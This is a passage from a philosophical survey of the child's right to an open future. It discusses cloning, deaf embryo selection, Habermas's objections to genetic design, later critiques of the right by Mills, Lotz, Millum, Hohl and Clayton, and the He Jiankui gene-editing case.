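Brock's comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the man can check his garage, whereas a girl who thinks she is bound to repeat her twin's life can test that belief only by living differently, which the belief discourages. Brock also limited his claim to people who mislead the twin unintentionally, so it would hardly cover parents who clone a concert pianist and raise the child on her predecessor's recordings. Still, most of what those parents do wrong is in the upbringing, so the example gives little reason to object to cloning itself.

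More seriously, Brock's reply works only if the twin is mistaken about genetics. Suppose the couple in the temperament case cloned a placid aunt. Their daughter might conclude that she is placid partly because her parents chose genes that tend to make people placid, and she could well be right. She could still take up any career she liked, but nobody could comfort her by telling her she was wrong about genetics.

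### Deaf children and reasonable life plans

In 1997, the year Dolly's cloning was announced, the American bioethicist Dena Davis applied Feinberg's right to an open future to choices that parents could already make or soon would. In *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Davis (1997) considered what a genetic counsellor should do when deaf parents ask for help to ensure that their child is deaf. Counsellors traditionally provide information and let their clients decide, but most start out assuming that it is better to hear, and such requests trouble them deeply. They tend to see a conflict between the parents' autonomy and the child's welfare. Davis thought it more useful to see a conflict between the parents' autonomy and the child's future autonomy.

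This framing avoids the dispute over how good deaf lives are. Many deaf people see themselves as members of a culture with its own language, and a hearing counsellor is in a poor position to tell them that their lives are worse than hers. But even if deaf lives go just as well, a deaf child will find some occupations and communities hard to enter, while a hearing child of deaf parents can learn to sign and move between both worlds. On Davis's approach, the parents' reason for wanting a deaf child, which is that she will share their way of life, begins to resemble the Amish fathers' reason for keeping their children out of high school.

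At least one such request was real. Green (1997), in *Parental Autonomy and the Obligation Not to Harm One's Child Genetically*, describes a researcher who helped identify the gene for achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism. When two people with the condition have a child, there is a one in four chance that the child will inherit two copies of the gene and die in infancy. The researcher was glad to have given such couples a way to avoid this. Soon afterwards, a person with achondroplasia whose partner also had it phoned to ask whether the test could identify fetuses without the gene, because the couple intended to abort those as well.

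Green proposed a different standard from Davis's. He argued that before conception, parents have no particular child in mind, only a child much like others, so the right comparison is with the health that other children born around the same time can expect. If parents carelessly or deliberately have a child who starts life seriously worse off than these others, she can reasonably feel wronged, even though she could not have been one of them. This standard works tolerably well for disease but offers little guidance in the temperament case, because there is no expected temperament for a child to fall short of.

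A few years later, a deaf couple in the United States used artificial insemination in the hope of having deaf children, and newspapers around the world covered the case. *Deafness, culture, and choice* argues that if the couple did anything wrong, they must have violated the right of their children, Jehanne and Gauvin, to an open future. But it also points out that all parents profoundly shape the person their child becomes by deciding her schooling, religious experiences and possible friends.

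If every upbringing narrows a child's future somewhat, the right needs a threshold. Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler proposed one in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), in a passage that Mameli quotes in *Reproductive cloning, genetic engineering and the autonomy of the child* (2007). They said parents should help a child develop the capacities for practical judgement and autonomous choice, and help her acquire enough skills to choose from "a reasonable array of different life plans" available in her society. Parents do wrong if they close off most of her opportunities to impose their own idea of a good life.

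This is much less than the "as many open options" that Feinberg sometimes asked for, and it applies equally to genes and to schooling. A genetic change that made a child fit only to be a pianist would be illegitimate. Mameli thinks that few parents would want such a change, and that the threshold must be fairly low anyway. Rich children have more opportunities than poor ones, yet hardly anyone believes that poor parents violate their children's rights by not giving them up for adoption by the rich.

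With a low threshold, many dispositions will pass the second requirement. The mild daughter in the temperament case meets it easily. The first requirement is more demanding. Mameli divides the ability to choose a life plan into comparing plans, selecting one, forming the intention to follow it and acting on that intention, and he points out that these steps take emotional as well as cognitive skills. The mild daughter would be able to select a plan, but Clara, at her most servile, would fail to do so however many were available.

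The standard measures a child's future against the life plans that her society offers. There was less reason to notice this weakness when the standard was proposed. If the founders' system in the preservation case has left only four respectable ways to live by 2126, a child who can choose freely among them seems to meet the standard fully.

### Habermas on being the author of one's life

Feinberg did not say whether the wrong lies in stopping a person from shaping herself later or in choosing her starting point for her. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) argued that choosing the starting point already threatens her freedom. He gave his main lecture on the subject at Marburg in June 2001, when Germany was debating whether to relax its law protecting embryos. *Habermas on the Human Future* (Rorty, 2004) connects the lectures with Germany's wariness of eugenics and with Habermas's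 long insistence that Germans must not forget their past errors. Habermas feared a "liberal eugenics", in which parents buy whatever traits they prefer, more than he feared the state.

Habermas generally thought that modern philosophers should say what is just and leave people to work out for themselves how to live. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he made an exception for threats to the conditions people need to lead lives of their own. His argument has five steps.

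Habermas's argument starts from Kierkegaard's account of what it takes to be oneself. A person goes back over her history, regrets some of it, accepts the rest as hers and takes responsibility for how she will continue. Kierkegaard could call such a person her own editor because she works with an existing history rather than inventing herself from nothing. Habermas uses "autonomy" to mean this kind of self-rule, together with the standing of an equal among others.

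The second step is that she needs a beginning that no other person planned. Her parents and teachers have formed much of her character. As *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom (2015)* reconstructs the argument, she can still think of herself as more than their product because she was born with something that preceded their influence. She lives and acts through her body, and she has to feel at home in it. Until recently, people received a random selection of their parents' chromosomes. Habermas thought people had always relied on this without noticing, because nobody could change it.

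Parents who design a child build their own intention into her body. They treat her genetic traits as features of a product, and so exercise a kind of control that Habermas thought people may have over things but never over persons. When she is older, she will experience their intention as an expectation, present in her own genetic makeup as well as in what they say.

Fourth, her parents made a decision about her nature when she could take no part in it, and she can neither reverse it nor make a similar decision about them.

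The last step concerns equality. All children depend on their parents, but they can normally meet them as equals once they grow up. Habermas thought that a designed child might never be able to, because the parents would have chosen part of the child's genetic makeup. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission had reported a similar complaint about cloning from Leon Kass, that the maker stands above his product, "not as an equal but as a superior". Habermas was also concerned about relations between whole generations, since later generations would live with decisions that earlier ones had made about their bodies.

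He exempted interventions that prevent severe disease, because parents can presume that a future person would agree to them. Metapsychology's *The Future of Human Nature*, a review of the book, explains that nobody could rationally refuse such treatment. Parents cannot presume agreement to a trait merely because they value it. (*Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* finds a tension here. If a person needs an unplanned genome to see herself as free, then curing her as an embryo should threaten her freedom too. Habermas could reply that a cure imposes no contestable values on her, but deaf parents would dispute that if the condition were deafness.)

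### What a child can answer

An obvious response to Habermas is that parents have always tried to determine what their children will be like. He agreed that upbringing is powerful and one-sided, but thought that a child can later challenge it.

Upbringing works largely through communication. A mother who teaches her son to be pious gives him reasons, or at least says things for which he can later demand reasons. He can argue with her as he grows up, and as an adolescent he can reconsider his whole upbringing, rejecting parts of it and making other parts his own. Habermas thought that this corrects, after the fact, the unequal relationship between him and his parents. A designed child cannot do the same with her genes. She can reproach her parents for choosing them, but the choice involved no communication she could have answered, and her objections cannot change the result. Habermas thought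 this left her only "fatalism and resentment".

He held a similar view of cultures. He wrote that a culture in a complex society can assert itself only by convincing its next generations, who can say no, and that there should be no nature reserves for cultures. The founders in the preservation case are trying to create such a reserve.

The contrast combines the ability to answer the people who are shaping you with the ability to undo what they have done. Someone may have only one of these. A man who grew up with a violent father may confront him, hear him apologise and still flinch at raised voices for the rest of his life. A woman with an inherited quick temper cannot argue with its source, but she may learn to control it.

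The tutor case also separates them. The company chooses the tutor's values before the girl is conceived, as a designer would, but she encounters those values through years of conversation, and she can contradict the tutor every day. That would satisfy Habermas if her objections could change how the tutor treats her, or at least help her make up her own mind. It would fall short if the tutor patiently answered every objection and nobody at the company ever heard them.

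### Whether genes have to fix anything

Critics have often accused Habermas of genetic determinism, the belief that genes fix what a person will be like. On this causal reading, he claimed that designed children would be unfree because their genes would determine their characters. That claim is false, because character develops through the interaction of genes and surroundings, and neither determines it alone. Some of his language lends itself to this reading, such as his references to "programmers" and to an adult who remains "blindly dependent" on someone else's decision.

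But he also wrote that the change would take place in the mind, however far genetic programming could go. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, quotes this passage to support a different reading, that the argument is about self-understanding. A woman who learns that her parents chose her genes may see herself differently, even if those genes had very little effect. The charge of determinism does not apply to this reading, which makes no claim about what genes cause.

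The argument still depends on whether people would in fact react like that, and Mameli sees no evidence that they would. Someone who disclaims responsibility for her actions loses her place as a full member of society, so designed people would have strong reasons, like everyone else, to claim responsibility. Mameli cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that people accept blame in return for credit, and mostly do so gladly. He also considers whether thinking of oneself as a product might resemble depression, which often persists after the sufferer has understood that it is unjustified. He answers that this way of thinking would begin with a mistake in reasoning, so people could prevent it by teaching children early that their parents' choices do not make them less responsible.

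That advice is sensible and would probably help many designed people. Habermas's weaker claim was only that nobody can rule out cases in which a child rejects what her parents intended. Mameli's arguments do not rule them out either, but the mere possibility of unhappiness is a weak reason to forbid anything, since it exists in every family.

Wienmeister defends Habermas by relying even less on predictions. On what she calls the ethical reading, the issue is what relations people want between parents and children, and whether they want to go on regarding one another as free and equal beings whom nobody designed. Habermas himself said that he was offering an orientation that counsels caution, not a conclusive moral argument. On this reading critics cannot refute him with a study of twins, but his case against enhancement is also much weaker. As Wienmeister acknowledges, a society could discuss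 the matter properly and decide in favour of enhancement. And if parents enhanced their daughter against society's wishes, it is not obvious that she would have a complaint of her own.

Habermas also wrote that once parents can choose genes, anyone can regard her genome as the result of something her parents did or failed to do. A child whose parents left everything to chance could then ask why they had not done more for her. This may well be a reason to regret the technology, but it means parents could not spare their child the problem by declining to use it.

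Wienmeister also admits that the ethical reading weakens the contrast with upbringing. Habermas set genes apart because their effects are irreversible, which is a claim about causes. If the argument does not depend on what genes do, choosing an embryo and choosing a boarding school both look like ways for parents to act on a view of the good life. To keep the contrast, Habermas's defenders would need to explain in detail how genes irreversibly affect a person's view of herself, which would again expose them to objections from biology.

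### Objections from ordinary parenthood

Most of the remaining objections compare designed children with ordinary ones. The American philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposed genetic enhancement on other grounds, made the simplest objection to the autonomy argument, which is that children whom nobody designs do not choose their genes either. Mameli makes a related argument that if people were fully responsible only when they were responsible for their own psychological make-up, nobody would be fully responsible for anything.

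Habermas can accept all this, because he objected to one person choosing another's traits and never said that undesigned people choose their own. It can matter whether chance or another person caused a condition, even when the result is the same. If damp has swollen your front door shut, you are as stuck as if your neighbour had nailed it up, but only the neighbour would have wronged you. Mameli's better objection is that parents intentionally produce traits all the time. A boy may be altruistic partly because his parents raised him to be, and people do not usually think this makes him less free.

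Habermas's argument therefore depends on his contrast between genetic design and upbringing, which Mameli also disputes. Mameli writes that many effects of early childhood are irreversible and many genetic effects on psychological development are reversible, so the two don't differ in general. People also allow parents to use quite severe methods to turn a small child into a tennis champion. Habermas's defenders reply that the tennis player can at least answer her parents. *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* says that critics have to show why this is not an adequate basis for treating upbringing and genetic design differently.

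The difference remains even though a four-year-old can do little answering, and the training may already have shaped her by the time she can do more.

The difference between choosing an embryo and raising a child is real, but it is one of degree. A small child can cry, sulk or turn out to hate tennis, and decent parents notice and change their plans. People choosing an embryo get no such signals, but some parents ignore the signals they get.

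Another objection is that some traits are useful whatever a person wants to do. According to *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, Nick Bostrom argues that enhancements could open more life plans than they block, and Mameli gives high intelligence as an example. The reply is that more options do not always make a person more autonomous. She also needs to be free to do what she wants, and her parents' plans for her may interfere. This reply seems right when parents choose perfect pitch and then insist on a musical career, but weak when they choose a better memory and have no particular plans for how their child will use it.

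The objection is weaker for dispositions. Patience probably helps in most ways of life, but mildness suits a mediator better than a trial lawyer, and obedience increases a person's opportunities mainly where those in charge reward it. Parents who say that a temperament is good for everything may only mean that it helps people succeed in the society they know.

Finally, the harm may come from parents' expectations rather than from genes. Davis (2009), in *The Parental Investment Factor and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, suggests that parents who spend a lot of money, time and effort on getting a child with particular traits are likely to feel entitled to the result, and may be intolerant if the child chooses another path. Davis is less worried when selection is easy, or when the parents are using in vitro fertilisation for medical reasons anyway. Mameli adds that people tolerate enormous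 expectations in other cases. A nation expects a monarch's eldest child to take the throne, but nobody concludes that monarchs should not have children.

Defenders of Habermas answer that a designed child carries the expectation in her own body, so she may find it harder to believe she can refuse. That may be so, but only if she knows what her parents did. If the harm comes from knowing, her parents could avoid it by not telling her, and few people who object to designing children would be satisfied with that. The royal example is not decisive either, since one could reasonably think it is hard on the heir.

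### Health, talent and temperament

These arguments were mostly about health and talent, and they apply less well to dispositions. Parents who prevent a fatal disease can presume their daughter's consent because almost everyone would give it, whatever their character. If they select for musical talent, she can weigh the talent against her other desires and decide she would rather be a vet. In both cases she has a point of view from which to judge her parents' choice.

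A chosen temperament is part of that point of view. As with Clara, the mild daughter's approval results partly from her parents' choice, so it cannot justify that choice the way presumed consent justifies a cure.

Habermas's worry about children who reject their parents' intentions also does not apply to her. He objected to enhancement as long as nobody could be sure that the child's intentions would harmonise with those of her parents. That harmony is much more likely if they choose her dispositions successfully. She will not resent her mildness, because mild people are slow to resent things, so the objection becomes weaker the more fully her parents succeed in shaping her. Mameli is optimistic that designed people will rebel against their parents' expectations, or endorse them if they wish, to the same extent as anyone else, but this is least likely to be true of people whose parents selected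 them for being agreeable.

The first requirement of Buchanan and his co-authors, the capacity for practical judgement and autonomous choice, does carry over. Applied to a disposition, it amounts to the test of revisability already needed for Clara's case. A disposition can fail that test whether parents produced it by choosing a gene or a school.

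## Doubts about the right, above all where preferences are shaped (2003–2025)

By the early 2000s, applied ethicists cited the right to an open future so routinely that few of them argued for it. In 2003 the philosopher Claudia Mills argued against the right in "The Child's Right to an Open Future?", which repeats Feinberg's title with a question mark added.

Mills's basic objection was that no upbringing keeps everything open. A girl who spends her afternoons on the violin can't spend them on gymnastics, and by sixteen it is too late to catch up. If her parents rush her between the two to keep both options open, she will probably end up moderately good at each, but not good enough for a concert career or the Olympics. Mills also thought that depth in one way of life may be worth more than breadth. *Bodily integrity and autonomy of the youngest children and consent to their healthcare* (2023)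 illustrates the worry with the image of a child whose options everyone is protecting, and who may spend her childhood in a long corridor lined with doors, never entering a room in case the other doors shut.

Being raised deeply in one way of life can also create options. Someone who moves to an Amish farm from the suburbs at twenty-five will never have quite the life of a person who grew up there. Amish and suburban childhoods each offer options that the other does not, so we cannot tell which child has the more open future by counting options. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* (2006) raises the questions of how else we could tell and whether closing off certain choices might be good for a child.

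In *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006), Mianna Lotz defended a less demanding right. Parents must help to provide a range of feasible and valuable options, and must try to develop the child's ability to find information, reflect critically and deliberate independently. The violinist can't complain about missing out on gymnastics if other worthwhile lives are within her reach and she can think about whether to go on playing. This right also allows a child to grow up immersed in one way of life, since she can still learn to judge it.

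Lotz's duties are sensible, but it is unclear where they come from. Feinberg's theory was attractive because he seemed to derive children's rights from adult rights that hardly anyone disputes. If parents owe a child only some of the options that an adult is free to choose, something other than those adult rights has to determine which ones.

### How much Feinberg's derivation proves

Millum developed this point in 2014 by separating three readings of the right. The strong reading requires others to protect, as far as feasible, every option that the future adult could permissibly choose. The moderate reading requires that she have some reasonable or especially important set of options and the skills to choose among them. Most philosophers who cite Feinberg, including Lotz, hold a view like this. The weak reading protects only the development of her capacities, above all the capacity for autonomy.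 Millum thinks few philosophers would reject the weak reading, but it settles few of their disputes, which are mostly about skills, options and preferences.

Feinberg wavered between the strong and moderate readings, but his method leads to the strong one. The adult right to freedom of occupation covers falconry as much as medicine, and it gives no basis for calling medicine a key option and falconry a minor one. Lotz's paper illustrates the difficulty. According to Millum, she endorses Feinberg's derivation, but when she works out what parents owe, she relies instead on arguments by Joseph Raz and Tamar Schapiro about helping people become autonomous.

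The strong reading of the right to an open future is hard to believe. If it requires adults to provide options, then securing freedom of political speech alone would be ruinously expensive, because every eighteen-year-old would need the means to publish a newspaper and broadcast on television. Millum gives two cases to show that the right would still demand too much if it only forbade parents to close options off.

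In one example, a popular sect admits only people who were baptised as infants. Its leader offers to baptise Graeme's six-month-old daughter at home for free, and she would never have to attend a meeting. Graeme refuses, so she can never join. In the other, Shamina takes an enticing job in a new city and moves her son to an adequate school that has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She knows his musical talent will go undeveloped. Both parents have closed off something their child would have been free to choose as an adult, but it is implausible that either has violated the child's rights.

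Millum sees no reason to give up these ordinary judgements for the strong reading without a sound argument for it, and he thinks Feinberg's arguments fail. A defender of the strong reading could reply that the judgements are prejudices, and Millum himself points out that people in Western societies believed for centuries that a father had almost absolute authority over his children.

Feinberg's comparison with the infant who loses her legs is misleading in two ways. Cutting off her legs would violate her present right to bodily integrity even if nobody expected her ever to walk. It would also destroy a capacity, whereas Graeme removed one option and left his daughter's capacities intact. A right does not generally entitle a person to particular opportunities to use it. For example, a man can have the right to own property without owning any.

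### From then to now

Millum also reconstructs a more formal argument from Feinberg. Autonomy rights protect certain choices, which other people may not make for someone without a very strong justification. A child who grows into an autonomous adult will have such rights, so others may not make those choices for her when she is an adult. Feinberg seems to conclude that they also may not make them for her while she is a child.

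Millum calls that last step invalid. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what that person decides now. In his example, Bailu asks Amitabh whether she can borrow his pen for next week. He refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow, but he says yes today, and that is enough to give her permission. A small child is not yet autonomous, so she has no autonomy to respect. People will have to respect her decisions in fifteen years, but it doesn't follow that they must avoid making choices for her today.

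The pen case differs from the child's because Amitabh makes a decision today and the child does not. The political philosopher Matthew Clayton offers a closer comparison, which Sabine Hohl recounts in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (2025). Clayton argues that a surgeon should not give a patient in a coma a nose job, or even improve his fertility, without waiting for him to wake up and asking him. Here a decision that nobody has yet made does seem to limit what others may do.

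Two differences weaken the comparison. The patient, like the infant in Feinberg's example, has a present right not to be cut into. And parents, unlike the surgeon, often can't wait, because, as Hohl notes, children form their values before they are autonomous. If a girl's parents put off all questions of value until she was eighteen, she would already have acquired values from somebody else. So the coma cases support a duty not to make an irreversible choice for a child if it can wait until she is grown. That duty covers sterilisation, and perhaps circumcision, but not much of an ordinary upbringing.

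Millum admits in a note that respect for autonomy might work differently for people who are not yet autonomous, and says that this is the point in dispute. His objection therefore shows that Feinberg assumed what he needed to prove, but leaves open whether someone else could prove it.

One attempt appeals to the purpose of rights. Equipping a child to exercise adult rights would be pointless if she then had no opportunity to exercise them, so she must be owed some opportunities too. Millum agrees, and thinks this would probably lead to a sensible moderate view. But it reverses Feinberg's order of argument, because we would have to decide which options people are entitled to before we could say what rights children have.

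### Doing without the right

Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, went further and argued that there is no compelling case for a distinct right of this kind, whether it forbids closing options or requires providing them. He thinks the justified claims people make in its name can be based on the child's interests or on other rights that nobody disputes. In one of Lotz's cases, for example, a child of atheist parents wants to go to a church meeting, and Lotz thinks her right to an open future means they should not prevent her. Millum had already replied in 2014 that the child wants to go now, and that respect for this wish explains the judgement just as well.

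He applied the 2025 argument to genetic tests for disorders that begin in adulthood and to selection for disabilities. Professionals have long advised against testing children when nothing done in childhood would reduce later illness. In *Rethinking the "open future" argument against predictive genetic testing of children*, Garrett, Lantos, Biesecker and their co-authors reported that this consensus had weakened, partly because children and families seem to cope adequately with the results. The main remaining argument against testing was that it makes an irreversible choice for the future adult, who might have preferred not to know. Garrett and colleagues concluded that an open future is not a right but an important interest, to be weighed against the child's other interests. If she has a right not to know, her parents' reasons for wanting the test hardly count, whereas if she has an interest,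 a doctor has to weigh the harm knowing would do against the good.

The right to an open future is harder to do without when parents select a disability, because the child's interests cannot easily ground a complaint if her life is worth living and she could not have had a different one. The reply on behalf of Clara, the servile daughter whose embryo her parents chose, relied on a right that others can violate without making her worse off. If Millum is correct, that right cannot be a distinct right to an open future. Clara may still have a claim to become capable of autonomous action, which is all the weak reading requires and which Millum accepts for children in general. At her most servile, she lacks that capacity. A deaf child normally has it, so anyone who thinks the deaf child's parents wronged her has to appeal to her range of options.

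Tubig (2023), in *Is a deaf future an “Open” future?*, disputes that appeal. Critics of deaf embryo selection assume that deafness narrows a child's opportunities enough to compromise her later autonomy. Tubig argues that no available interpretation of an open future justifies treating deafness as inherently bad for autonomy. The critics would have to show that deafness restricts people's opportunities in general, whatever society they live in. Tubig thinks attempts to show this neglect the social and relational side of autonomy.

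This objection is persuasive against anyone who treats openness as a property of genes. A deaf girl in a town where most people sign has opportunities that she would lack elsewhere. The objection is less help to parents choosing an embryo today, who know roughly what society their child will live in and cannot change most of it. They might reply that society is then at fault. That could well be true, and the child's complaint would be partly against people other than her parents, but she would still have fewer options.

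### What adults may do to each other's wants

Millum treats separately the case of a child who keeps all her options but has had her wants chosen for her, which the arguments above do not cover. He argues that a right-in-trust is only an adult right protected early, and that adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone. Friends, novelists and preachers change what people want all the time and do not need permission. So shaping a child's preferences does not violate any adult right in advance.

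If the argument works, Feinberg's right does not cover the mild daughter in the temperament case, and it does not require parents to be neutral. Millum doubts that neutrality would be desirable. Feinberg wanted parents to follow a child's natural inclinations, but a lazy child benefits from exercise and a shy one from practice socialising. Most people would criticise parents who left their daughter's moral character entirely to her, even if they did so for the sake of her self-determination.

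Millum thinks some ways of changing people's preferences are wrong. Hypnotising a man without his consent to rid him of his desire for whisky would generally be wrong, but telling him about the evidence that heavy drinking causes cancer is not. A car dealer may show a customer that a car meets her stated needs, but using covert sales techniques that trigger automatic responses is at best questionable. In each pair the preference changes in much the same way, so the wrongness must come from the means.

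The other possible wrong is damage to the capacity for autonomy. Parents who brainwashed their daughter until she was unable to think for herself would wrong her, but Millum thinks the wrong would lie in the damage to her capacity, not in the preferences she ended up with. He also leaves open the possibility that some values are wrong to instil. Racial prejudices instilled in childhood, for example, may affect a person's preferences long after she has stopped believing anything racist.

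This last example deserves more weight than Millum gives it. The woman has examined what her parents taught her and rejected it, but she still feels uneasy around the people they taught her to despise. Her reasoning works well, but revisability includes being able to give a value up as well as examine it, and she has lost the ability to give up this preference.

### Gentle and constant

Millum's two exceptions are easiest to apply when the means are obviously nasty or the damage is severe. Here is a case with neither. Nora's parents want her to spend her life in the village where their family has always lived. They never lie to her, threaten her or punish her. From her first weeks, whenever she takes an interest in something close to home, they are visibly delighted and join in. When she asks about anywhere else, they answer kindly and briefly, then change the subject. They chose her babysitters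 and her teacher because they do the same. At eighteen, Nora has excellent exam results and enough money to live anywhere, and she wants to stay.

Nora has plenty of options and can argue about politics as well as anyone, so she can think for herself. It is also hard to point to a wrongful act by her parents, since every parent sometimes smiles at one question and changes the subject after another. Millum defines manipulation as illegitimate control over another person's decisions without coercion, and thinks it is wrong because it fails to respect that person's autonomy. He infers that worries about manipulation do not apply to young children, who cannot yet decide on the basis of reasons. By the time Nora was old enough to be manipulated in this sense, her parents had already done most of the shaping of her preferences.

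On Millum's account, Nora probably has no grounds for complaint. This view has some merit. Many people love the place they come from because their parents did, and a principle that implied all of those parents had acted wrongly would be absurd.

But whether she has a complaint should depend on whether she can examine her attachment to home, which he does not discuss. Suppose a friend offers her a room in Lisbon. If she can imagine living there, compare it with the village and then turn it down, she is free to keep or drop that attachment, whatever its origin. But if the idea makes her so anxious that she puts it out of her mind whenever it comes up, she can't examine the attachment, however well she reasons about everything else. Even entirely gentle treatment can damage the capacity for autonomy, and the damage can be confined to a single subject, where a general test of her reasoning would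 not detect it.

The premise that adults have no right against others shaping their preferences also has a weakness. The premise is plausible because an adult who dislikes a sermon can leave, or ask somebody else what they think. But if someone secretly arranged for everyone a man met over eighteen years to steer him mildly in one direction, he would surely have been wronged, although no single conversation wronged him. If adults have a right against that, others can violate it in childhood. It would be a right against control over all the influences on a person, which is much narrower than a right to have one's preferences left alone.

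Hohl draws roughly this line between influence and control. Parents may try to convince a child of their religion or their veganism, as long as they do not try to determine whether she accepts it. They must encourage questions, tell the truth and respect other people's values, and they must not punish disagreement or make the child pretend to agree. Hohl thinks conditioning fails these tests, as when children join in prayers before dinner and weekly services and become Christians before they realize it.

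Hohl adds that good manners are not enough, because children depend on their parents. Parents must also make sure that the child is really influenced by other adults whom they do not control and who do not simply share their views. An atheist couple would have to let somebody make the case for Christianity, though they could keep away anyone who teaches harmful views, such as support for corporal punishment. Nora's parents meet several of Hohl's conditions, but they discourage certain questions and have chosen everyone around her for sharing their views. Hohl would say that they wronged her by trying to control the outcome, even if the attempt had failed and she had moved to Lisbon at the first opportunity.

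Hohl's account is mostly about conveying views, and she remarks that it is difficult to influence a child's views before the age of two or three because the child cannot understand them. That is true of doctrines, but a baby can learn what makes her parents smile, and she may become disposed to stay close to whatever is familiar before she has any views to question. In those earliest years, a rule about honest discussion helps her less than the requirement that several independent people help raise her.

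### A ban on enrolment

Clayton would reject even Hohl's limited permission. Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, argues that parents may not enrol a child in any contested ideal of how to live. Enrolment includes baptising her, or encouraging her to pray or to believe, when the aim is to make her, say, a Christian or a Muslim. The ban also applies to resolute atheists who teach a young child to reject religion, and to parents who steer a child towards an occupation or a controversial view of sexuality. It applies even if the parents also make sure that she can later decide for herself. On Clayton's view, Graeme would have wronged his daughter by accepting the baptism to make her a member of the church, whereas on Millum's strong reading he seemed to wrong her by refusing it.

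Clayton starts from the fact that citizens do not choose the state they are born into, and that it forces them to do things. For these reasons many liberals, following John Rawls, conclude that the state should act only on principles that citizens can accept whatever their religion or idea of a good life. Clayton points out that children do not choose their parents either, and that parents also force them to do things and greatly affect their lives. He concludes that the same restraint should apply to parents.

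One objection is that a state which imposes a religion overrides its citizens' convictions, whereas a three-year-old has no considered convictions to override. Clayton replies that the child can reject her enrolment as an adult, and that such a rejection is morally troubling. He adds that parents cannot predict which beliefs she will hold, because people who think freely about religion end up disagreeing, and that they can bring her up well without enrolling her in anything. He thinks these points together give parents a weighty reason not to enrol her.

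Clayton makes exceptions to parental neutrality. Parents should give a child enough reasoning ability to choose and pursue her own goals, and they should teach her justice and morality, because nobody's claim to independence covers wronging others. If the only way to save a drowning child is to shove Arthur into the pond, it does not matter that Arthur sees no duty to help. Parents may therefore cultivate moral dispositions. The exception for morality does not cover mildness in the temperament case, because it extends only to what people owe one another, and nobody owes it to others to agree easily. In *Independence for Children* (March 2025), Clayton adds that religious schools should be phased out, and sums up the aim as an upbringing from which people are not alienated later in life.

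Hohl answers that Clayton treats every attempt to persuade a child as an attempt to impose something on her. Unlike a patient in a coma, a child who asks questions and argues back takes part in forming her own values. Hohl also stresses that Clayton's rule is mainly about motives. Under that rule, if two families feed their children meat, only the one that aims to raise a meat-eater does wrong. Adam Swift (2020), in *Parents’ Rights, Children’s Religion*, defends a similar rule on different grounds. He thinks a parent's authority rests on the value of the relationship with the child, and that parents exceed that authority when they deliberately try to influence her religious views. By Hohl's account, Swift would let an atheist father tell his son about his atheism if the two could not be close otherwise, but not in order to make the son an atheist.

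Clayton's appeal to later rejection has a further difficulty when shaping succeeds. He objects to making a child serve ends that she later rejects, but Nora does not reject hers, and Clara never will. If parents could be certain that their daughter would approve, his argument would give them no reason to hold back. Clayton could reply that nobody can be certain of this about a person who can think for herself, so parents could guarantee her approval only by damaging that ability. This is a good reply, but in the hardest cases he would then be objecting to the damage rather than to the enrolment.

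### Three grounds of complaint

A person whose wants others have shaped can still complain on one of three grounds.

She may have lost revisability, either because she cannot seriously examine a value she was given or because she has rejected it but cannot get rid of it. This complaint does not depend on how she acquired the value, whether it is good, or whether she is happy with it. It can apply to one value while the rest of her judgement is sound, and the loss is a matter of degree. The complaint also needs the least theory, because even Millum's weak reading of the right includes a claim to become able to think for oneself.

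A person may complain that others tried to shape her values by wrongful means, such as lies, threats, covert tricks that bypass her reasoning, or control over everyone who might have told her something different. She has this complaint even if the attempt failed and she grew up quite free. But it requires that somebody did these things to her, so it fits a pupil or a daughter more naturally than a person whose parents only chose her embryo.

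Or she may have too few decent lives open to her, however clearly she thinks about them. Feinberg's method cannot settle how many is too few, so the answer has to come from an account of what people are owed. Her range of options also depends on the society around her, so the people responsible for it may include many who never met her.

Habermas and Clayton would add that setting another person's starting point or ends already wrongs her. But Habermas's argument depends on how she comes to see herself, and Clayton's on what she later rejects, so under either argument someone who has considered her values freely and is glad to have them has little ground for complaint.

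## Gene editing and embryo screening, and whether anyone is made worse off (2018–2026)

In late 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV and their mother did not. He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable both copies of the gene CCR5 and so make the girls immune to the virus. But one twin had the change in only one of her two copies, and some cells in both girls were not edited. The experiment also did little to protect them from their father's infection, because washing his sperm had already nearly eliminated that risk. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

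Editing seemed to escape the non-identity problem. The embryo that became Lulu existed before the edit, and He Jiankui could have implanted it unedited. If the edit one day gives her cancer, she can say that she could have lived without the edit. Clara can't make that comparison, because her parents selected her embryo for servility rather than editing it. But if a couple edited Ruth's embryo to make her servile instead of independent, that looks like giving her the drug a few months earlier, and she would lose the same 20 points.

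### Before there is an embryo

Sparrow (2021), in *Human germline genome editing*, argued that this picture starts too late, because a couple who want an edited child will usually decide this before they have any embryos. The decision commits them to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which changes when they conceive and so which child they have. CRISPR can also miss some cells or damage other genes, so a careful clinic would edit several embryos, test them and implant the most successful. If the couple had decided against editing, they would almost certainly have had a different child, so on the usual comparative account the decision neither harms nor helps the edited child.

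Sparrow allowed for one possible exception. Scientists might edit a line of stem cells and transfer the nucleus of one cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. All the candidate embryos would then be genetically identical, so choosing among them might not change who was born.

Lulu and Nana fit Sparrow's account fairly well. Their parents could not afford IVF, and He Jiankui paid for it. Without the experiment, any children the couple had would have been conceived naturally and would have been different people. Magni (2024), in *Is Germline Genome Editing Identity-affecting?*, replies that some time passed between choosing the embryos and editing them, during which He Jiankui could have changed his mind. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ over whether to start the comparison when the couple joined the experiment or just before the edit.

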